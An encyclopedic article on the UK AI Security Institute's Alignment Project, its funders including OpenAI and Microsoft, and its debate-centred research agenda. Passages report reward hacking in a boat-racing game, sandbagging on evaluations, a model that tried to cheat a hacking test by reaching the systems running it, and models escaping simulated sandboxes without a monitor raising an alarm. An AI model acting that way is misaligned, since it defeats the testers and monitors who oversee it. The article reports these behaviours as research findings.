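# OpenAI and Microsoft's funding of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

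## Alignment research and the UK AI Security Institute before the fund

On 19 and 20 February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft were joining the backers of the Alignment Project, an international research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI pledged $7.5 million, about £5.6 million. The government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total fund at over £27 million, including support from Microsoft and others. The government also announced the fund's first 60 grants, which went to projects in eight countries.

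### The alignment problem

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, without unintended harmful behaviour. A misaligned system pursues ends its developers or users did not intend, which can happen without malice and even in fairly simple systems. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game about racing boats. They wanted it to win races, but they trained it on the game's points, which are awarded for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire, for a higher score than human players usually got by finishing the race. The training worked in the narrow sense that the program scored highly, but the score was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

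That case was easy to deal with because anyone watching could see the boat going in circles. Language models are harder to supervise. A common method is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers they would rate highly. This works only as well as the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model writes a very long computer program and the rater has an hour to check it. A program with a flaw the rater misses is rated as highly as a correct one, and a flawed program that looks tidier is rated higher. The training therefore favours whatever passes inspection, and the more capable the system is relative to the rater, the more wrong answers pass. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for proposed methods by which people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

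A related difficulty is that a model may hide something it can or would do from the people testing it before release. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists several forms of this behaviour, which the field calls sandbagging. The model might take the forbidden action only very rarely. If it misbehaves once in ten thousand runs, it has about a nine in ten chance of getting through a thousand test runs without a slip. It might also hold back until it sees evidence that testing is over, or recognise that it is being tested. Running more tests helps catch rare misbehaviour but does little against a model that can tell when it is being tested.

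AISI has since met a cruder version of the problem in its own work. During a test of hacking ability that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the systems running the test. AISI noticed because the model was clumsy enough to set off a security alert, but later models may not be as clumsy. AISI reported that the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing.

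### Where the problem stood in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was an early backer of the Alignment Project, published *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the dangers its own models pose. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, noted that the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

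METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the low rating was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The main reason for the low rating weakens as models become more capable, and capabilities rose quickly through 2026.

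On 2 December, AISI published its own report on monitoring, which developers fall back on when they cannot be sure that a model is aligned. A second AI model reads the first one's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and raises an alarm or blocks a step. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning has less to check when the model can work out more without writing it down. According to the main figures given by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

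A second experiment asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, against less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so the rate over all runs is about 16%. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. The results show what a supervisor would miss if a model tried to escape, but they don't measure how often one would try unprompted, since these models were following instructions. OpenAI expects the same trend. Its researchers concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that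 models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, though they called their measures imperfect proxies.

### AISI and its Alignment Team

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that advises the government on what advanced AI systems can do and what could go wrong with them. It describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Much of that work concerned deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, crime and dangerous uses of chemistry and biology. AI companies let AISI examine some models before release, which gave it more access than most university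 researchers have.

AISI had no separate alignment team until 2025. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind for AISI and became its Chief Scientist, recounts the earlier work in *Reflections on AISI*, on the site naml.us. Soon after he started in April 2024, he and his colleagues formed a Safety Case Team, named after the structured arguments engineers use to show that a system such as a nuclear plant or aircraft is safe in a stated setting. They later split the team because the work differed depending on how far off a risk was. Companies already had safeguards against misuse, so AISI could attack those and report the weaknesses. No developer had yet put in place measures for AI control, which tries to keep a possibly misaligned system from doing damage, so AISI's researchers had to simulate these defences before trying to break them. Irving calls alignment, the problem of building a system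 that won't attempt harm, "subtler still".

According to the research agenda, there are no known reliable methods for stopping a sufficiently capable system from getting around its safeguards. The Alignment Team chose to begin with honesty, reasoning that a deceptive system could hide its other faults, while an honest one could at least help with the remaining research. The team's main tool was what the agenda calls an asymptotic guarantee, a mathematical proof that if a training process has converged, then some claim about the trained system holds, for instance that it answers a class of questions truthfully. Converged here means roughly that the process has settled on the behaviour its rewards favour.

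The argument depends on conditions that are hard to meet. A model cannot learn the best behaviour if it never tries it during training, so the team also needed ways to guarantee enough exploration. The situations a model meets after release differ from those in training, and further training can correct for this only on average, which is little protection where a single dishonest answer could do serious harm. People also make systematic mistakes in the judgements that training relies on, and a proof that assumes good judges does not cover those mistakes. The agenda therefore calls for complexity theory, game theory and learning theory to develop the proofs, and for machine learning and cognitive science to find out whether the proofs' assumptions hold for real models and real people. One government team could not employ enough specialists in all these fields, and the agenda names grants and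 published lists of open problems as ways to involve outsiders.

### The two earlier grant schemes

AISI announced its first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and received over 300 applications. More than 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, an expert panel assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose 20 projects, fewer than 7% of the applications. Each grant was worth up to £200,000, for a maximum of £4 million in total. The projects in AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* are mostly about what happens when AI enters existing institutions, with topics including disinformation during security incidents, language models in clinics, AI in court decisions, and automation in high-hazard industries. A few are closer to alignment, such as work by Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford on how AI systems should handle hard choices.

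The Challenge Fund, which opened on 5 March 2025, focused more on the technology itself. It offered universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on unsolved questions in AI safety and security, including attacks on AI systems and their misuse. AISI's *Grants* describes a two-stage application. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which AISI used to check eligibility and fit. Shortlisted applicants then developed a full proposal, typically over two weeks, with help from an AISI researcher called a Research Sponsor. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, against milestones, so grantees had to cover salaries before being reimbursed, which is easier for a large university than for a small nonprofit.

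Neither scheme was designed for alignment research, and £200,000 is a small sum for it. It can pay a few researchers for about a year, but it cannot also pay for many large training runs, and it gives an established mathematician or economist little reason to move a whole group to a new subject. The Alignment Project later set its usual maximum at £1 million.

### What researchers outside the labs lacked

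*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI's announcement of the February 2026 grants, lists people, time, computing power and collaboration as what alignment research had historically lacked. Money can buy most of that, but access to the most capable models is harder to buy because they belong to a handful of companies (the frontier labs) that guard them as trade secrets. Outsiders can usually send a model questions and read its answers, but some research needs more. Irving's examples are full-scale reinforcement learning, in which developers train a frontier model by rewarding its behaviour over very many attempts, and "full whitebox access", meaning the freedom to inspect and alter the model's internal workings. University groups typically lack the hardware for full-scale reinforcement learning and the permission for whitebox access.

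Outsiders who do get access depend on the company's terms. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors. That is a good commercial reason, but the redactions leave other researchers unable to check the work.

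Much alignment research doesn't require frontier models or heavy computing. A proof about what a training process rewards takes mathematicians and time. An experiment on how people misjudge expert arguments needs human participants, and many ideas about training can first be tested on small models or models with downloadable weights. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the announcement of its pledge, OpenAI argues that labs are uniquely placed to do work that depends on frontier models and heavy computing, but have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. It adds that outside work matters most if today's dominant methods don't scale, since a field in which everyone has worked on the same methods would then have few alternatives.

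Irving came to a similar view after leaving DeepMind. When he left, he assumed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside an AI company, which he now calls "a bad take". In his account, labs naturally favour the research that only they can do and then come to see it as the important research, while shared tastes and some groupthink narrow their focus further. Both OpenAI and Irving have an interest in making this case, OpenAI as a donor explaining its gift and Irving as someone about to start an independent research organisation. Still, it would be odd for a frontier lab to concede the point if it were not at least partly true.

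The two kinds of work also overlap. AISI's agenda requires experiments to check whether theoretical results hold in practice, for example whether training reaches the outcome assumed in the mathematics. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing this requires access to a large model. Outside researchers could therefore start much of the work on alignment with little more than salaries, but to finish it they would need computing power and a partner with access to frontier models.

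## The launch of the Alignment Project in July 2025

On 30 July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, a fund that offered outside researchers salaries and computing power. According to the UK Government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £15 million in funding. It would provide grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital for companies working on alignment. AWS rents out computers over the internet, so research groups can use the credits to train or test models without buying their own hardware, but not to pay salaries.

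The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* listed typical awards of £50,000 to £1 million per project and allowed larger ones. AISI planned to tailor the mix of cash, credits and advice from alignment researchers to each project.

Companies could also apply. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explained that universities and nonprofits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for a stake in the business. A forum post aimed at founders, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, listed $100,000 for a very young company and up to $1–2 million for others. No backer published a total for the venture capital. The coalition apparently still had to find some of it, since Schmidt Sciences (2025), one of the philanthropies involved, wrote at the launch that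 the project would "also seek venture capital".

### What the £15 million included

The backers gave slightly different totals. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the most exact figure, £15.9 million, or 29 million Canadian dollars. Schmidt Sciences wrote "up to $20 million", about £15 million at the time. In December 2025 the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the coalition was distributing "up to £15m" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It is unclear whether the total includes the £5 million in AWS credits, an amount much larger than the differences between these figures.

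The best evidence that the credits were additional to the £15 million comes from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity in the coalition. Its article *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) describes a fund of over £15 million, then lists the credits among the things the fund would provide "in addition". AISI also told applicants that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", which sounds like cash, although a fund can also distribute credits.

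The Canadian government's wording, however, suggests that the £15.9 million included AWS's credits. It called the sum an investment from a coalition that included AWS, and AWS announced no contribution other than credits.

No public source settles whether the total included the credits. CIFAR's wording is more direct, so the credits seem somewhat more likely to have been extra, but neither organisation was trying to explain the accounts. If the total included the credits, about £11 million remained for everything else; otherwise, the package was worth about £21 million, counting the credits at face value. It is also unclear whether the total included the venture capital, and nobody published its size.

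### The founding backers

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* describes a coalition of governments, industry, venture capital and philanthropic funders, few of which published what they gave.

| Backer | What it is | Contribution made public |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | British government research body, leading the fund | Staff time; no cash figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | Canadian government body, and the charity that runs its grants to researchers | Up to 1 million Canadian dollars |
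| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Britain's main public funder of research | No figure |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British government agency for high-risk research | No figure |
| AWS | Amazon's cloud computing business | Up to £5 million in credits |
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | No figure; press reports mention computing resources |
| Schmidt Sciences | Nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt | No figure |
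| Halcyon Futures | Nonprofit that backs new AI safety organisations | No figure |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture capital fund for AI safety start-ups | No total |

Canada was the only public funder to disclose a cash amount, and its million dollars was about 3% of the £15.9 million total. Adding the AWS credits, which may not count toward that total, brings the share with a known source to about 35%. AISI presumably supplied much of the rest, since it led the fund and financed some projects directly, but it did not publish its share.

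UKRI and ARIA may have brought little new money. At the launch, Charlotte Deane, head of UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with AISI. Nora Ammann of ARIA welcomed opportunities to partner on mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced AI, which would complement an existing ARIA programme. Both statements are consistent with new funding, but also with the agencies coordinating their existing plans with AISI's.

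AWS said its credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test the safety of models. Anthropic's part is less clear. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources alongside AWS. But the British government attributed the credits only to AWS, and the statement it published from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark mentioned no specific contribution. The press reports are plausible, because AISI told applicants that it had a compute budget with "AWS and other providers".

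The fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, now offers "cloud computing and API credits". API credits are prepaid use of a company's models through its ordinary software interface. A frontier lab is an obvious source for them, but the site doesn't list the provider, and it now also lists OpenAI and Microsoft, which joined in 2026. The credits make large experiments cheaper but don't by themselves give researchers whitebox access.

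OpenAI was not a founding backer, but it was already working with the British government. The two had signed an agreement that month on AI security, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*.

Schmidt Sciences did publish figures for its AI safety programme, which is separate from the Alignment Project and had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects by the launch. The Safe AI Fund belongs to Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund makes initial investments of $100,000, along with mentoring from Ralston. That figure matches the lower amount in the forum post. The upper amount of $1–2 million is harder to trace. The post also named Google DeepMind as a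 collaborator, but the official lists of backers did not include it.

### How the money reached researchers

The Alignment Project's founding backers kept their funds separate, so AISI was not free to spend all the money on the proposals it ranked highest. Applicants used a single portal run by DSIT, and AISI handled the first review, but each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. A successful applicant's institution then signed an agreement with whichever funder or funders were paying.

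The terms depended on the funder. AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. This may be because AISI expected to make decisions in November 2025, and a four-month project could then finish before the government's financial year ended in March. Only certain funders accepted applications from companies, and British subsidy rules could also exclude a business that had received more than £315,000 in grants over three financial years. AISI told applicants that whether they needed approval to publish their results would depend on the project and its funder.

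A partner could pay grantees itself, as the Canadian charity CIFAR did. CIFAR reserved its money for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four recipients in February 2026, each with 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year and a possible extension for a second. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute to which two of them belong, stated that the funding came from CIFAR's own Canadian AI Safety Institute Research Program. Although CIFAR pays for their projects, the researchers are part of an international fund led from Britain. They also receive computing resources and expert support.

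Each Canadian grant is worth about £90,000 at the exchange rate the Canadian government used in July 2025, which puts it near the bottom of the Alignment Project's range. The four grants cost 660,000 Canadian dollars in the first year. The rest of the million would cover a second year at the full rate for only two of the projects, unless CIFAR adds money.

CIFAR also counts the four grants among the sixteen projects in its own programme, so adding up AI safety funding from the two organisations' announcements would count those grants twice.

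This arrangement probably made it easier to attract backers. Canada could take part without sending public money to foreign universities, AWS could give computing time instead of cash, and the Safe AI Fund could invest in companies as it already did. OpenAI's 2026 grant used a different arrangement, in which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer the money.

Spreading £15 million over several funders makes it less flexible than keeping it in one account. A proposal might impress AISI's reviewers but not suit a funder with money left, because of its country, its length or the applicant's legal form. Outsiders also can't tell from the total how much of the money AISI controlled. City AM reported that some unnamed researchers doubted that voluntary coalitions could keep pace with the technology.

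### The reasons for the fund

The government presented alignment as a matter of both security and economic growth. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the work was central to AISI's efforts to safeguard national security and protect the public from the most serious risks of AI. He also expected more reliable AI to bring growth, better public services and skilled jobs. The government called a lack of trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, and argued that solving alignment would remove that barrier and help Britain keep a competitive edge.

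In the same announcement, Irving said progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development", and warned that highly capable misaligned systems could act in ways people could not control. He thought international coordination was necessary, and hoped the fund would increase the chance that very powerful AI serves humanity safely.

The two cases overlap, since the government also acknowledged that today's methods of control would probably be insufficient for more capable systems. But they suggest different measures of success. People can come to trust a system that is not aligned, which would increase adoption as the government wanted but worsen the danger Irving described, because more would depend on the system. Timing also matters more to Irving's case. A method for aligning a powerful system is much less useful if it arrives after developers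 have built and released that system, while research that increases public trust is useful to the government whenever it comes.

By December the government's explanation had moved closer to Irving's, at least in Parliament. Narayan said AISI had launched the fund because unintended behaviour might lead to a loss of control over advanced AI, a possibility that many experts take seriously. The minister did not mention adoption or growth, though the question was about AI systems that escape human oversight.

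### How large the fund looked in 2025

The Alignment Project's £15 million (about $20 million) was a lot of money for alignment research at the time. Transformer, a publication about AI, estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its own main funder. The £15 million was also nearly four times the £4 million maximum for AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants.

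The comparison with Open Philanthropy makes the new fund look somewhat larger than it was, because the $12 million was one organisation's funding for a single year, while the $20 million came from a coalition and was for projects that could last up to two years. If the $20 million included the AWS credits, the remainder was only about $14 million.

ARIA, one of the founding backers, had announced £59 million for its own Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, almost four times the Alignment Project's initial total. Safeguarded AI concentrates on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, while the Alignment Project invited proposals from a wider range of fields, including computer science and cognitive science.

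At the launch, the government invited other governments, philanthropies and companies to contribute research grants, computing power or venture funding. Transformer noted that the White House had called for similar research funding a week earlier.

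## The research the fund asked for

At the launch, AISI published an agenda of the research it hoped to fund. According to its *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, even when the systems may attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. The first problem is the subject of AI control, and the second is alignment proper.

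AISI arranged the agenda by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so that an economist or a psychologist could quickly find questions in familiar terms. Most entries break a problem into smaller ones, only some of which had earlier work that AISI knew of. Applicants could also propose other topics, and AISI pointed them to similar lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control.

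In the Alignment Project's post about the agenda on the forum LessWrong, the authors wrote that they had deliberately focused on areas they thought the AI safety community underrated. They also admitted that the agenda was uneven, since many of the alignment questions concern debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. They said this reflected what their own teams and collaborators had worked on so far, and asked readers not to take it as a ranking.

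The agenda still leaned heavily toward debate. Irving co-wrote the paper that introduced debate and the two later papers on which much of the agenda's theoretical part builds. The agenda listed ten specific problems for complexity theorists on improving debate, but no subproblems under the entry inviting wholly new approaches to alignment.

### Debate before a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei were working at OpenAI when they proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is a game for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this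 game than refuting a lie.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow this single line of argument until one of them has no good reply, so the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. If both debaters have played well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

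To work out what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a computer program. Complexity theorists call a program feasible, roughly, if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is a much larger class than the questions such programs can answer alone. It contains every question a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves. The 2018 theorem states that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that gets the right answer from a debate between optimal players.

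The proof is short, because a standard theorem already allows any PSPACE question *q* to take this form:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) = 1

In words, there is a statement x₁ such that, whatever the reply x₂, there is a further statement x₃, and so on, after which the judge H accepts. This describes a debate in which one side chooses the odd-numbered statements and the other chooses the even-numbered ones. The side arguing for the true answer has a winning strategy. Without debaters, the judge could settle only questions it can answer by itself, though a single adviser would let it also settle those whose solutions it can check.

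The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly, no matter how much computing that takes, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues called such results analogies. Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed, revealing six pixels between them to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge picked the right digit for 88.9% of the pictures, against 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. Competition helped a weak judge a good deal, but the debaters could mislead it only through their choice of pixels and could not lie about what a pixel showed.

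### A dispute over a million steps

Suppose two debaters, A and B, agree on the starting data for a computation with 1,000,000 steps but disagree about the result, and the judge has no time to run it. A states what the computer's memory holds after step 500,000. If B accepts this, their disagreement must arise in the second half, and if B rejects it, in the first half. Either way, 500,000 steps remain, and the debaters agree on where those steps start but not on where they end.

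A then states the contents of the memory halfway through the remaining stretch, and B again accepts or rejects them. The stretch shrinks to 250,000 steps, then 125,000, and after 10 rounds to fewer than 1,000. After 20 rounds a single step is left, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The judge starts from the memory both sides accept, carries out that step and checks whether A's claim was right. A computation of a billion steps would need about 10 more rounds.

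This works because B can tell whether A's midpoint is correct, which requires B to have run the computation or to know a shortcut. A modern computer can easily run a million steps, but the 2018 theorem also covers computations whose length grows exponentially with the length of the question, and no real debater could run those.

Randomness in the steps is another difficulty, because a dishonest A could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together very improbable, such as a long run of heads in coin flips. Every step would pass the judge's check, but the result would still be misleading.

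*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed both problems. In its version of debate, an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing to win, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper also treated human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Most of the well-known results on checking long computations require an exact mathematical definition of every step, and some are false once the steps can consult an oracle. The paper avoided this problem by making two debaters compete.

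In one of its protocols, A writes out all the steps, B points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does somewhat more work than the computation itself takes, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. For the million-step dispute, this replaces 20 rounds with one very long document and one objection. The debaters can also question independent copies of each other, which makes it harder for either to keep a false story consistent.

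The authors added a protocol to handle randomness and varying human opinions. In it, A states probabilities and both sides contribute to the random draws. They imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. A excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

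The number of ratings grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can move when individual human answers shift slightly. The saving disappears once K approaches the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a million steps. There is therefore no saving for a review whose conclusion depends on many delicate judgements.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assumed that a person with enough time could check the complete written argument. They also assumed that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right. Requiring a complete argument is probably the most restrictive assumption, because a very capable system might reach correct answers for which no written argument of manageable length exists.

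### Arguments that do not split neatly

In 2020, *Debate update* described a problem with the debate game that the 2018 theorem had not covered. Barnes and Christiano had run experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges, and they fixed several other problems. For example, dishonest debaters would change the meaning of an ambiguous statement halfway through, so the researchers let opponents question a saved copy of the debater who had made it. But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a conclusion is wrong and neither can find the mistake.

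Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, but no one knows an efficient way to find the factors of such numbers on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it either. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on factoring the number. Halving the range again doesn't help. In the million-step dispute, B could compute the midpoint and see which half was wrong, but here the honest debater would have to guess at every round, and almost every claim the judge checked would be true.

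A judge might learn to distrust that trick. The physics questions worried Barnes and Christiano more, because there the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. They described a general way to construct such arguments. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater has either arrived at something true or assumed enough falsehoods to support nearly anything.

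An honest argument can also be long and depend on every step being true. If it has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. A judge who is 99% sure of each step therefore has little reason to trust the conclusion, even when it is correct.

Much human knowledge doesn't come as a chain of steps. Barnes and Christiano noted that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument a layperson could check. A doctor may rely on having seen many similar patients. Other conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, none of which is decisive, so the mistake may not lie in either half of the argument. A debate that follows one line of argument can miss what the evidence as a whole supports.

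### Prover-estimator debate

In the summer of 2025, shortly before the fund opened, Irving and two Google DeepMind researchers proposed a debate protocol that no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. A prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. An estimator estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, alone and in combination. The prover then challenges the estimate for one subclaim as too high or too low.

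That subclaim becomes the next question, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining subclaim. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new figures contradict its old ones in the direction the prover named, and loses if they do so in the opposite direction. These gains and losses grow each round, so the final comparison with human judgement counts most.

Suppose the prover splits a false answer into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, the opponent would have to pick one to attack and would pick a true one three times in four. The estimator can instead be certain that the whole answer is false while giving each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. Because the prover can't locate the flaw either, the subclaim it picks is probably true, and it gains little from an estimate that is off by only 25 percentage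 points. If the prover hides the flaw among four subclaims again, the error at the next level is about 6 points.

The main theorem limits what each side can gain. Let *d* be the number of levels the argument splits into and ρ a measure of how fragile it is. An honest prover that knows the answers to its subclaims can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some estimator can keep the average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where *p* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is an error term that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. If η is small enough, a prover that answers more questions correctly can get a higher payoff.

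The guarantee for honest provers depends on the argument being stable, which means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because an error in any step invalidates the proof. The researchers suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

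A correct argument can still lose if it is unstable. The protocol is designed this way because it cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and rejecting a true answer is usually safer than accepting a false one. This limits what the method can be used for. Beth Barnes, who had described the problem in 2020, commented on the post that announced the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions up.

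The promise that the estimator needs only "comparable" computing power also needs qualification, because the paper's bound on the estimator's size grows with q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where *q* is the number of subclaims per round and *n* is the length of the question. With four subclaims, five levels, ρ = 2, and an η small enough to distinguish a prover that is always right from one that is right nine times in ten, the formula gives more than 100 billion operations multiplied by the length of the question. Many of those operations may consult the prover. This is an upper bound with its constant left out, and a trained estimator might need far less. AISI evidently saw the problem, since its *Computational Complexity Theory* invited applicants to remove one of these factors or prove that nobody can.

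AISI also asked whether there was a better definition of stability. The July 2026 version of the paper disclosed that the definition used in an earlier preprint had caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had since joined as authors, found and repaired the error. The repair preserved the protocol, but until then the written proof of a central result behind the agenda was invalid.

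Other theorists have since extended the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) showed that polynomial-length debate can settle the same questions even if the judge looks at very little of the transcript. The number of queries the judge makes grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so a million-bit question needs on the order of 20. The 2023 paper had relied on competition between debaters, but *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removed the need for a second debater in some computations that consult human judgement. That could be useful if it carries over to real systems, because the method wouldn't depend on two AI systems refusing to collude.

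### The questions for other disciplines

Several of the agenda's other areas examine conditions that the debate theorems assume. Economists have long studied how to get good work from someone who has different goals and knows more than the person paying. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* draws on a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll about employers who don't know everything an employee could do. The best contract in that case is linear, meaning it pays a fixed share of what the employee produces. The employee then profits from an unforeseen option only if the employer gains too.

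Carroll assumed, however, that no available action could severely harm the employer. At worst, a salesperson on a 10% commission sells nothing and earns nothing. An AI system with access to a company's computers could cause enormous losses, and a commission of zero wouldn't prevent that. AISI asked what arrangement is best when such actions are possible and reducing the chance of harm also makes the system less useful.

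One open problem in learning theory is how to tell whether training has reached the outcome that a proof describes. The debate theorems concern equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Training improves a model in small steps, so it can stop where no small step helps even though a very different strategy would do better. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether theory can detect this. Without such a test, a developer may not know whether a correct theorem applies to their model.

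Even at an equilibrium, the guarantee holds only for most cases. If a method fails once in 10,000 decisions, a system that makes a million decisions will fail about 100 times. AISI therefore also wanted ways to limit what a system can do in the cases the guarantee doesn't cover.

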